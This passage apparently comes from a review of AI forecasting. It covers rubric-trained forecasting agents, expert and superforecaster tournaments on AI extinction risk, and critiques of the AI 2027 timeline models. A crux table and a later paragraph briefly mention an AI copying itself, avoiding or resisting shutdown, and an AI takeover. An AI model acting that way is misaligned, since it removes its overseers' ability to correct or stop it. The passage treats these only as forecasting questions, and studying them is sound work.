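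The full system has been tested on more questions. On the Polymarket questions in its main evaluation, it scored 0.1225, against 0.1342 for the same language model searching and reasoning in the usual way. The two setups differ in several parts, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from building the model first.

The system's written record also makes errors easier to locate. Cao and colleagues used a language model with access to the outcomes to review each forecast on a set of share-price questions. By the model's assessment, the system had included 74% of the important facts available at the time. News of an Iran ceasefire was a major cause of a market rally. The system's search summaries often mentioned the news, but only about half of the forecasts included it as a factor. Where a summary mentioned it and the forecast left it out, the error came after the search. Because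 the reviewing model had access to the outcomes, it may have rated some facts as more important than they were beforehand.

### Scoring each step

*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a forecasting system two kinds of notes on past questions, one about which factors to look for and one about how to turn evidence into a probability. It uses both kinds because it is rarely clear from an outcome which step failed. The notes improved average accuracy with both language models tested.

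Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, score the steps directly. They divide a system's work into segments, and a second language model grades each segment without knowing the outcome. The grades cover five areas:

- **Search:** whether the queries target facts that could change the forecast, and whether the system stops when more searching is unlikely to help.
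- **Evidence:** whether the sources are reliable and relevant, and whether the system treats repeated reports as separate confirmation.
- **Inference:** whether the system separates facts from assumptions and considers competing scenarios.
- **Probability:** whether the number has a sound basis and changes only when the evidence justifies it.
- **History:** whether the system's notes accurately preserve what it found and what it concluded.

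Each area has three criteria scored from 0 to 2. The reward for a segment is the average across the areas, but a serious fault, such as an invented fact, makes the reward −1. Chai and colleagues used these rewards to train a 35-billion-parameter model with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. They also gave the model a note-taking tool that lets it summarise its findings and clear the raw search results. The table shows Brier scores on 229 ForecastBench questions and 126 Polymarket questions.

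| Version of the model | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Original, rubric training with PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Original, rubric training with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| With notes, no training | Not tested | 0.193 |
| With notes, trained on examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| With notes and examples, then PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| With notes and examples, then GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

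Rubric training improved accuracy in most of these comparisons, but the size of the effect depended on the setup. PPO gave the best scores when the model could take notes, but it made the original model worse on Polymarket. GRPO hardly changed the model's Polymarket score after the model had learned from examples. The market price scored 0.134, better than every version of the model.

The training used one combined reward, so the results don't show whether better searching or better reasoning produced the gains. Training one version on only the search grades and another on only the probability grades would test this more directly.

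It is also unclear how closely errors in the process relate to accuracy. In 150 runs on 30 questions, runs with a detected error picked the right outcome about as often as runs without one. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes are too noisy to reveal bad reasoning, but the result could also mean that many of the errors they looked for don't matter much. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because there were only 30 separate outcomes and the measure scores a 51% forecast the same as a 99% forecast.

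### Applying the results to people and long-range forecasts

These tests show how much particular AI systems gain from search, and people may gain more or less. A human expert wouldn't normally forecast with knowledge a year out of date, as the AIA system did without search. She also wouldn't normally give a probability after reading less than one page.

Platt scaling also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts in Alur and colleagues' comparison, and the best setting for them was almost the same as the one the AI system used. This is probably due more to the pull towards 50% in combined forecasts than to how individual people forecast.

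These results are harder to apply to questions that resolve years ahead. Most of the tests used questions that resolved within days or months, often after someone had published a strong clue. For a question about 2035, search may help less and the choice of model may matter more.

Backtesting can't easily measure how well AI systems forecast many years ahead. To score a ten-year forecast now, a researcher would need a model trained on nothing written after 2016, and today's capable models have all been trained on later text. A developer could train a new model only on old documents, but would have to keep later information out of the entire training set.

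A researcher could still give an AI system the same file many times to check whether its timeline estimates are consistent, without waiting weeks between trials as they would with people. If its dates varied by five years on the same file, a two-year change after adding a new report would be hard to attribute to the report.

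## Expert panels and surveys on AI timelines and risk

A researcher can't remove an expert's knowledge, but she can have experts who disagree talk to one another for weeks and see whether their forecasts converge. If they still disagree after sharing their evidence, the disagreement seems to come from integration, meaning how they weigh that evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies, in 2022 and 2023, that are relevant to this inference, and since 2025 it has surveyed a standing panel about AI.

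### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in four stages. They forecast the risks from nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI up to 2100, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. The organisers rewarded people for persuading others as well as for being accurate.

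Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

The groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to arguments about extinction.

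Participants also shared less evidence than the format suggests. One participant recalled in the comments that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the question, and that other people's notes seemed hastily written. Critics of the tournament suspected that many superforecasters had never properly taken in the case for AI risk. If so, the disagreement could have come from differences in the evidence forecasters had taken in.

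### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested this suspicion in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in 2025.

Eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants took part. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had written good explanations. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The organisers expected each concerned participant to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%.

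The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle the argument. The rest of the discussion took place on a forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

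The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even the fall to 20% owed little to the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which was changing fast in the weeks after GPT-4 came out. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the risk, which was new evidence from outside the project. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason.

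### What a crux can explain

A *crux* is a nearer-term question whose answer should change a forecaster's long-range estimate. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidates and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which will be settled by 2030. Each forecaster estimated how likely an event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the forecaster's risk estimate for the case where the event didn't happen.

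A good crux needs a real chance of going either way and a large effect on the forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues measure this as the *value of information*, and their worked examples match the standard formula from information theory:

value of information = H(r) − [c × H(r₁) + (1 − c) × H(r₀)]

Here r is the current risk estimate, c is the chance of the event, and r₁ and r₀ are the risk estimates with and without it. H measures uncertainty and equals −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) for a probability x. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% and gives an event a 35% chance. If her estimate would be 28% with the event and 15.7% without it, learning whether the event happens would remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average.

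Most of the cruxes had a smaller effect than that on the typical participant. The table shows group medians, so a row may not describe any individual participant.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk with / without it | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk with / without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
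| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Both groups would learn a lot if people they trust changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would signal surprising new evidence. Faster economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of powerful AI, would not change how the typical member of either group judges the risk.

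The question about METR was expected to bring the groups closest together. Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how much learning the answer would be expected to narrow each pair's disagreement. For the median pair, the gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, a reduction of about 1.2 points, or 5%. The figures usually quoted for the study are therefore right, but 22.7 points is the gap within that pair. The gap between the group medians was 24.9 points at the start of the project and 19.9 at the end.

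The 5% is the expected effect of learning one answer by 2030, and much of what the groups disagree about concerns what happens after that, so the other 95% doesn't measure disagreement over how to weigh evidence. Nobody gave forecasts conditional on several events at once, so the combined effect of the cruxes is unknown. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% also can't expect to change it much. If she thought there was more than a 10% chance that she would later raise it to 1% or higher, her estimate today would already have to be above 0.1%.

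Even a perfect crux wouldn't show which stage a disagreement came from. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that a burst of economic growth caused by AI would make extinction 90% likely, and that the risk is tiny without it, but Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether the growth happened would remove almost all of their disagreement. It wouldn't show whether their estimates of the growth differed because they had read different things or because they had drawn different conclusions from the same things. A crux identifies the subject of a disagreement, and someone would then have to run the substitution test on that subject to find the stage.

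### Does lasting disagreement point to integration?

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a mathematical result by the economist Robert Aumann that perfectly rational people must have the same estimates if they start from the same prior beliefs and their current estimates and rationality are common knowledge between them. Since prior beliefs are part of integrating evidence into estimates, participants who really knew each other's estimates and still disagreed must differ somewhere in that integration.

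But a difference in how people integrate evidence needn't be an error, because they can reason correctly from different priors. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster puts it at 25%. Both then learn something that they think multiplies the odds by ten. The sceptic moves to 1% and the concerned forecaster to 77%. They gave the evidence the same weight, but the gap between them tripled. So changes in percentage points are a poor guide to whether two people weigh new evidence in the same way.

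The argument also requires that each side has absorbed everything the other side knows, at least as far as its estimates reflect it. In a survey at the end, both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, which is decent evidence that neither had overlooked them. But arguments are only part of the evidence. The concerned participants included people who had worked professionally on AI safety, and some sceptics said that technical questions, such as the future price of computing power, were well outside their expertise. Eighty hours of reading may not replace years of watching models fail and improve. The assigned reading was also one-sided, because the sceptics studied the case for concern but the concerned group had no equivalent reading list on, say, how often past predictions of disaster came true.

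Differences in background knowledge are unlikely to fully explain the disagreement, because two of the sceptics were domain experts and several concerned participants had strong forecasting records. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing AI specialists who disagree with one another, or by giving both groups the same material and asking each person what else they relied on.

The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated, while the concerned group was more willing to follow a chain of reasoning. Under the rule used so far, this is a difference in integration, because it concerns how much a known argument should count. A better-designed discussion might not resolve it. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests studying whether people who trust such arguments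 forecast more or less accurately, which would show whether other forecasters should adopt either group's weighting.

The size of the gap depends partly on what the question covers. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which doesn't require the death of people in remote places, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The concerned estimate was about 30 times the sceptical one, down from more than 160 times for existential catastrophe, although the gap in percentage points was wider. The groups were much closer on the chance of at least one bad outcome over the next thousand years, from a list that covered extinction, halved populations and widespread misery. The concerned group put this at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. That question changed both the period and the outcomes, so the results don't show how much each change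 narrowed the gap.

The period considered probably matters a great deal. The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. So the groups largely agreed that AI would reach a very demanding capability milestone this century, but disagreed about what would follow. The study is not evidence of a split over capability timelines, although two people who both give a 90% chance by 2100 can still have median dates decades apart.

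Forecasters could interpret even the conditional questions differently. Rosenberg and colleagues note that when imagining an AI resisting shutdown, a concerned forecaster may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a minor incident that technically counts. Their answers would then differ because they had imagined different events.

The result is harder to generalise because the organisers chose people who disagreed, and the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through one persuasion tournament. These participants are probably harder to persuade than forecasters picked at random. People also hold on to their views in disputes outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more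 complicated answer. Selection explains why the gap between these participants was large and lasting, but not how they came to disagree.

The 2023 study is therefore good evidence against the simple explanation that the sceptics hadn't heard the arguments. It is weaker evidence that the groups disagreed mainly because they combined evidence differently, since the two groups never had the same evidence. In a stronger test, each group would compile its best evidence, and everyone would then read both collections and estimate how much each item should change the odds. If the groups agreed about the items but not about the final odds, the difference would come from their priors or from evidence outside the collections.

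### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Some of the XPT's questions already have answers. One asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%.

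Both forecasts score very poorly when treated as predictions of a yes-or-no event, with Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. A miss on one question could be bad luck, but both groups also underestimated AI on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. The four misses aren't independent, because the same surge in language models lay behind all of them.

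The XPT forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Evidence gathered by then could not have included the models of 2024 and 2025, so even the best research would have left some of the error. But forecasters could have learned, from information that was public while the XPT was still running, that earlier predictions of AI's progress in mathematics had been too slow. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes how its author checked a first set of forecasts in the summer of 2022. The results on the benchmarks, which included a set of competition problems called MATH, were far into the upper tail of what those forecasters had expected.

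Superforecasters who never saw the MATH results made a gathering error. Those who saw them and still gave 2% may have made an integration error, although a single year of surprises on a benchmark is modest evidence about a gold medal three years later. The institute's summary gives the forecasters' probabilities but not their reasons, which an analyst would need to tell these cases apart. An explanation that dismissed the MATH results would suggest underweighting, but one that didn't mention them would be ambiguous, because people don't write down everything they know.

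Across the 38 tournament questions settled by mid-2025, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, and even the median of many forecasts didn't clearly beat it. Anyone with the past data could have run that formula, which suggests that where it was more accurate, the forecasters lost accuracy when integrating the evidence into an estimate. But the institute points out that the formula did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. There is also less of a past trend to extend for an Olympiad medal than for a benchmark score.

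Experts made better forecasts on AI than superforecasters did, but this may be because experts expect more from the technologies they study, not because they understood AI better. Experts also expected more progress on climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. For example, the median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

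The people who did best on these questions disagreed about the long run. The institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and estimates of the risks by 2100. The Olympiad result is therefore a reason to expect faster progress in mathematics than superforecasters did in 2022, but it is little help in choosing between the 0.12% and 20% estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

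### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Every month, the institute asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) new questions about AI. The panel includes computer scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and the institute compares their answers with the public's. Panelists give numerical answers and written reasons. Because many of the same people answer each time, the institute can see how individuals change their minds.

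An average date from such a panel hides two kinds of variation. One is each expert's own uncertainty, and the other is disagreement between experts. If every expert gives a full distribution, the two add up:

total variance = average variance within experts + variance between experts' mean dates

For example, if one expert's mean date is 2035, another's is 2055, and each has a standard deviation of 10 years, the variance within experts and the variance between them are both 100. Half of the total variance therefore comes from disagreement, which sharing evidence might reduce, as the adversarial collaboration tried to do. The variance within experts could shrink only if they all learned something new or had been too unsure to begin with.

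In LEAP, individual uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters are both large. The median expert's 25% and 75% dates for AGI are 26 years apart, which reflects individual uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives an example of disagreement from a survey in November and December 2025, which asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

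Almost immediately after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems and scored 33%, reaching the median forecast for 2030. A reader's comment on the institute's post suggests a clue that forecasters may have missed. When the question was written, the best models had each solved only one problem, but they had solved different ones, so three of the 15 (20%) were already within reach of some model. The headline score didn't show this, so the forecasting error may partly reflect a failure to gather evidence. But even forecasters who saw only the headline score should have allowed for large jumps, because each problem was worth nearly seven points.

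Panelists' written explanations show that they sometimes gave similar forecasts for different reasons, so agreement can be as hard to interpret as disagreement. Their forecasts for data centre construction and the value of AI companies were similar, but some thought there was a bubble while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without adding staff. The median expert expected new graduates and other beginners to remain about 7% of hires at large technology companies, but some experts cited AI in their explanations and others cited the wider economy. Forecasters who agree for different reasons could disagree sharply after a single piece of news.

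### What changed by the spring of 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey, which asked how much AI will matter in 2040. Respondents answered on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

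Individual answers moved much more than the averages. About 15% of participants gave answers more than a full level higher than before, and 11% gave answers more than a full level lower. Some of those whose answers fell may have read discouraging evidence, but some of the movement is probably noise. There is no record of what participants had read, so the survey data can't distinguish the two explanations.

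In the same survey, experts forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 and the year in which that horizon would reach eight hours. Both forecasts come from the same group with the same evidence, so comparing them can test how well the experts integrated that evidence before the outcomes are known. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast of 3.4 hours by December implies that the horizon doubles about every 216 days. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in September 2027.

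| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Eight hours, if that pace continued | Median forecast for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

All three groups gave later dates than their own short-range forecasts imply. Experts may expect progress to slow. They may also have answered the questions separately without noticing the tension between their answers. The ten-year difference among the public looks more like inconsistency than a belief that progress will slow. The comparison uses group medians, and it would be stronger if the institute compared each person's two answers.

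METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Comparing answers from before and after that date would show how much one new measurement changed respondents' views, provided that late respondents didn't differ from early ones in other ways.

### When the question is the problem

LEAP's AGI question is about what most panelists will agree on. This provides a clear way to settle it, but it also makes the answers easy to misread, because a forecaster could be confident that AI will pass the threshold and still doubt that most panelists will agree it has.

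An early LEAP question asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI's development. An early summary misread the average answer as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute later corrected the wording. The two quantities can differ greatly. For example, a forecaster might be 95% sure that progress will be moderate but still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, because people judge such things differently. She would answer about 25%, even though her probability of rapid progress would be no more than 5%.

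This error occurred in elicitation, not in either stage of her forecast. An evaluator who scored the 25% as a probability of rapid progress would blame her for a mistake made after she had finished forecasting.

A milestone's definition can also differ between the question and the report. The institute's account of the 2026 survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead defines it as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. A system might meet one definition years before the other, so a reader who relies on the footnote could apply the panel's median of 2050 to the wrong milestone.

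The answer format can matter even more than the definition. In a public survey that accompanied the XPT, people who expressed the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about the subject or about probabilities. Unless the effect is far smaller for them, it would still alter the comparison between 0.12% and 20%.

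## Quantitative timeline models and their revisions

A published timeline model shows more of how its authors got from evidence to a date than a survey answer does. Readers can see the inputs, the equations that combine them, and any adjustments the authors made to the result. They can then change one of these, keep the rest, and see how far the date moves. This is the substitution test, and with a published model it takes minutes and doesn't require a second team of forecasters. For example, *The practical value of flawed models* describes editing the code of a 2025 model to set the probability of one suspicious-looking growth curve to about zero.

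Publication has limits, though. A model can state a parameter to three decimal places without recording what its author had read before choosing it.

### From time horizon to automated coder

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, describe the most detailed public model of this kind. Its main output is a projection of how far AI will automate and speed up AI software research over time. The headline milestone for coding is the automated coder, which could replace an AI company's whole coding staff. The calculation of its date runs roughly as follows:

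1. The authors project how much computing power and how many researchers the leading company will have. They expect growth to slow as chips, money and recruits run short.
2. Researchers and AI systems use these resources to improve AI software. Progress depends on coding labour, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Each further improvement takes more effort than the last.
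3. The model multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get *effective compute*. If a company has twice the training compute and its software is three times as efficient, effective compute is six times as high.
4. METR's 80% time horizon grows with effective compute. In the authors' preferred version, each doubling of the horizon takes less additional effective compute than the one before.
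5. Each author chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need. The model finds the effective compute that corresponds to it, and the date when the company gets there.
6. AI systems that code better speed up step 2, which brings the date forward.

The authors run the model many times with different parameter values to get a distribution of dates. The model's later stages cover the automation of research taste and the path to superintelligence.

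Kokotajlo and colleagues say that only some of their model's parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They also adjust the model's output. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions. An evaluator can score the raw output and the adjusted forecast separately to see whether the adjustments help.

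METR's much smaller model provides a check on the larger model's equations. METR concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification and that the most important uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how to translate effective compute into the share of real tasks that AI can automate. Better measurements could resolve much of the first uncertainty. The second concerns what the measurements imply, so it is more a problem of integrating evidence than of gathering it. The two models' agreement is only modestly reassuring, because they could share a wrong assumption about either uncertainty.

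### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The AI Futures Model replaced an older model that the same group had published in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The older model forecast a "superhuman coder", a stronger milestone that requires AI to work about 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) examined the older model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and objected to the model's data, the shape of its growth curve and its use of judgment.

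Most of the complaints about data were small. The timelines model set the current 80% time horizon at 15 minutes, with no uncertainty, although METR's chart had wide error bars. A graph that the authors used to promote the forecast gave one AI model a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, left out the two earliest AI models, and didn't come from the timelines model. Lifland agreed that the graph misrepresented the timelines model's typical output. The graph didn't affect the forecast, but anyone who compared new results with it was not testing the timelines model.

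The objection to the curve was more serious. Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt ÷ T₀)^(log 2 ÷ log(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T₀ ÷ α. With the model's median values (a first doubling time of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1), this takes 45 months whatever the starting horizon.

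Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, the curve reaches 1.5 working months (250 hours) in about 29 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, it takes only 15 months longer. If horizons doubled every 4.5 months instead, the same change in starting point would add more than 13 years. The form of the curve is a choice about how to integrate evidence, and it largely determines how much the evidence on current horizons can affect the forecast.

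Titotal also drew six curves through METR's data and read off when each would reach the horizons that two of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Reaches Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
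| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | Never | Never |

titotal doesn't claim that the six are equally likely, and some of them fit only if the forecaster has a reason to ignore certain points. But the evidence file is nearly the same in every row, so almost all the variation in dates comes from integration.

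Later measurements have narrowed the range a little. The record 80% horizon in the spring of 2026 was about 3 hours, which makes the first two rows look wrong. It takes longer to tell a superexponential from an exponential with the same starting point. Without any speed-up from AI research, AI 2027's superexponential rises from 15 minutes to 115 minutes in the first year, while steady doubling every 4.5 months reaches 95 minutes. METR's error bars are much wider than that gap. After two years, the superexponential reaches 38 hours and the exponential reaches 10 hours.

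Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that growth faster than exponential is plausible because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. That supports acceleration at some point, but it doesn't support the assumption that, starting in 2025, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They accepted that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary, and Lifland's revised model added uncertainty about the 10%. They also dropped one argument for the curve, about shrinking delays between training and release, after titotal showed that it implied slower growth. The objection to the curve's form therefore undermines their confidence in that curve, but it doesn't show that growth will stay exponential.

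The model also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. Titotal ran the equation for this speed-up backwards and found that it implied progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up was 3% to 30%. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demands too close a match with past data in several places, and that a model meant for the next few years needn't fit 2019 perfectly. But this test seems fair, since it compares the equation with an estimate from one of the model's own users. The authors' reply mostly didn't address it, and the same part of the model later accounted for the largest share of their next revision.

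The forecasters' preferred method relied on judgment most visibly in its use of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which AI had not yet matched the best human experts. In the write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores and estimated that AI would reach that level between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used the forecasters' own ranges: August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. Titotal complained that readers would think the curve fit had produced the forecast.

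The authors defended adjusting a fit by judgment, and they have the better case here. When titotal let the data set the curve's ceiling, the fit implied, implausibly, that AI had almost stopped improving, at about half the score of solutions that people had already written. But the authors should have labelled the adjustment, because otherwise an evaluator who found the date wrong would blame the curve fit. Lifland acknowledged that the write-up should have been clearer and that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

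### The revision of December 2025

With Lifland's median parameters, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the AI Futures Model, a shift of about five years. Measured from the old model's exponential version, the shift is 3.25 years. Kokotajlo and colleagues published an approximate breakdown of the five-year shift, and the last column of the table assigns each part to a stage where the breakdown allows it.

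| Change | Delay | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years | New evidence |
| Other parameter updates | About 0.4 years | Unclear |
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | About 2 years | Integration |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year | Unclear |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | About 1 year | Integration |

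Changes in how the evidence was integrated therefore account for at least three of the five years, and new evidence accounts for between 0.6 and 2 years. The authors likewise say that better modelling changed their views more than new data did.

The two-year item has several causes. The old model included an unnoticed assumption that software improvements never get harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the milestone, and a bug accounted for about half of that overestimate. The bug is a clear case of integration error, because fixing it changes the estimated date without any change in the evidence.

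Even the 0.6-year figure depends on the authors' choice to count only 80% time horizons, when Claude Opus 4.5 had just done well at the 50% level. The published figures are also rounded. The order in which the authors made the changes can alter each one's share, but they don't give it.

In another rerun, Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential curve with an exponential and kept his other parameters. His forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With an exponential and a doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030. He preferred the superexponential for theoretical reasons that data couldn't yet test.

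Some of the apparent revision came from how newspapers reported the forecasts. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) complain that several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with its new median. In a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the most likely year, so the two would differ even if nobody had changed their mind. The newspapers also mistook the website's default dates, which used Lifland's parameters, for Kokotajlo's view.

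### The revision of April 2026

Three months later the forecasts shifted back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project lists the reasons without saying how much each contributed. It adopted METR's new task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

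The last change is hard to classify because it is unclear from the update what impressed Kokotajlo about Opus 4.6. The model was new evidence, but its measured time horizon was already included in the trend. If he was impressed by the same abilities that METR had measured, he counted them twice, by both speeding up the trend and lowering the requirement. If the model was more useful at real work than its time horizon suggested, he had new evidence about how horizons relate to usefulness, and lowering the requirement was reasonable.

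The project published enough to estimate roughly how much this cut mattered. In Lifland's reruns of Kokotajlo's model, raising the required horizon from 1 year to 125 (about seven doublings) delayed the automated coder by 14 months, an average of two months per doubling. Going from one year to three is 1.6 doublings. If doublings get shorter as horizons grow, those 1.6 take at least 3 months, and at most 9 even at the old doubling time of 5.5 months. So the lower requirement explains perhaps a sixth to a half of Kokotajlo's move of about 18 months. Lifland's forecast moved by at least as much, and the update reports no change in his requirement, which also suggests that the faster trend accounted for most of the change.

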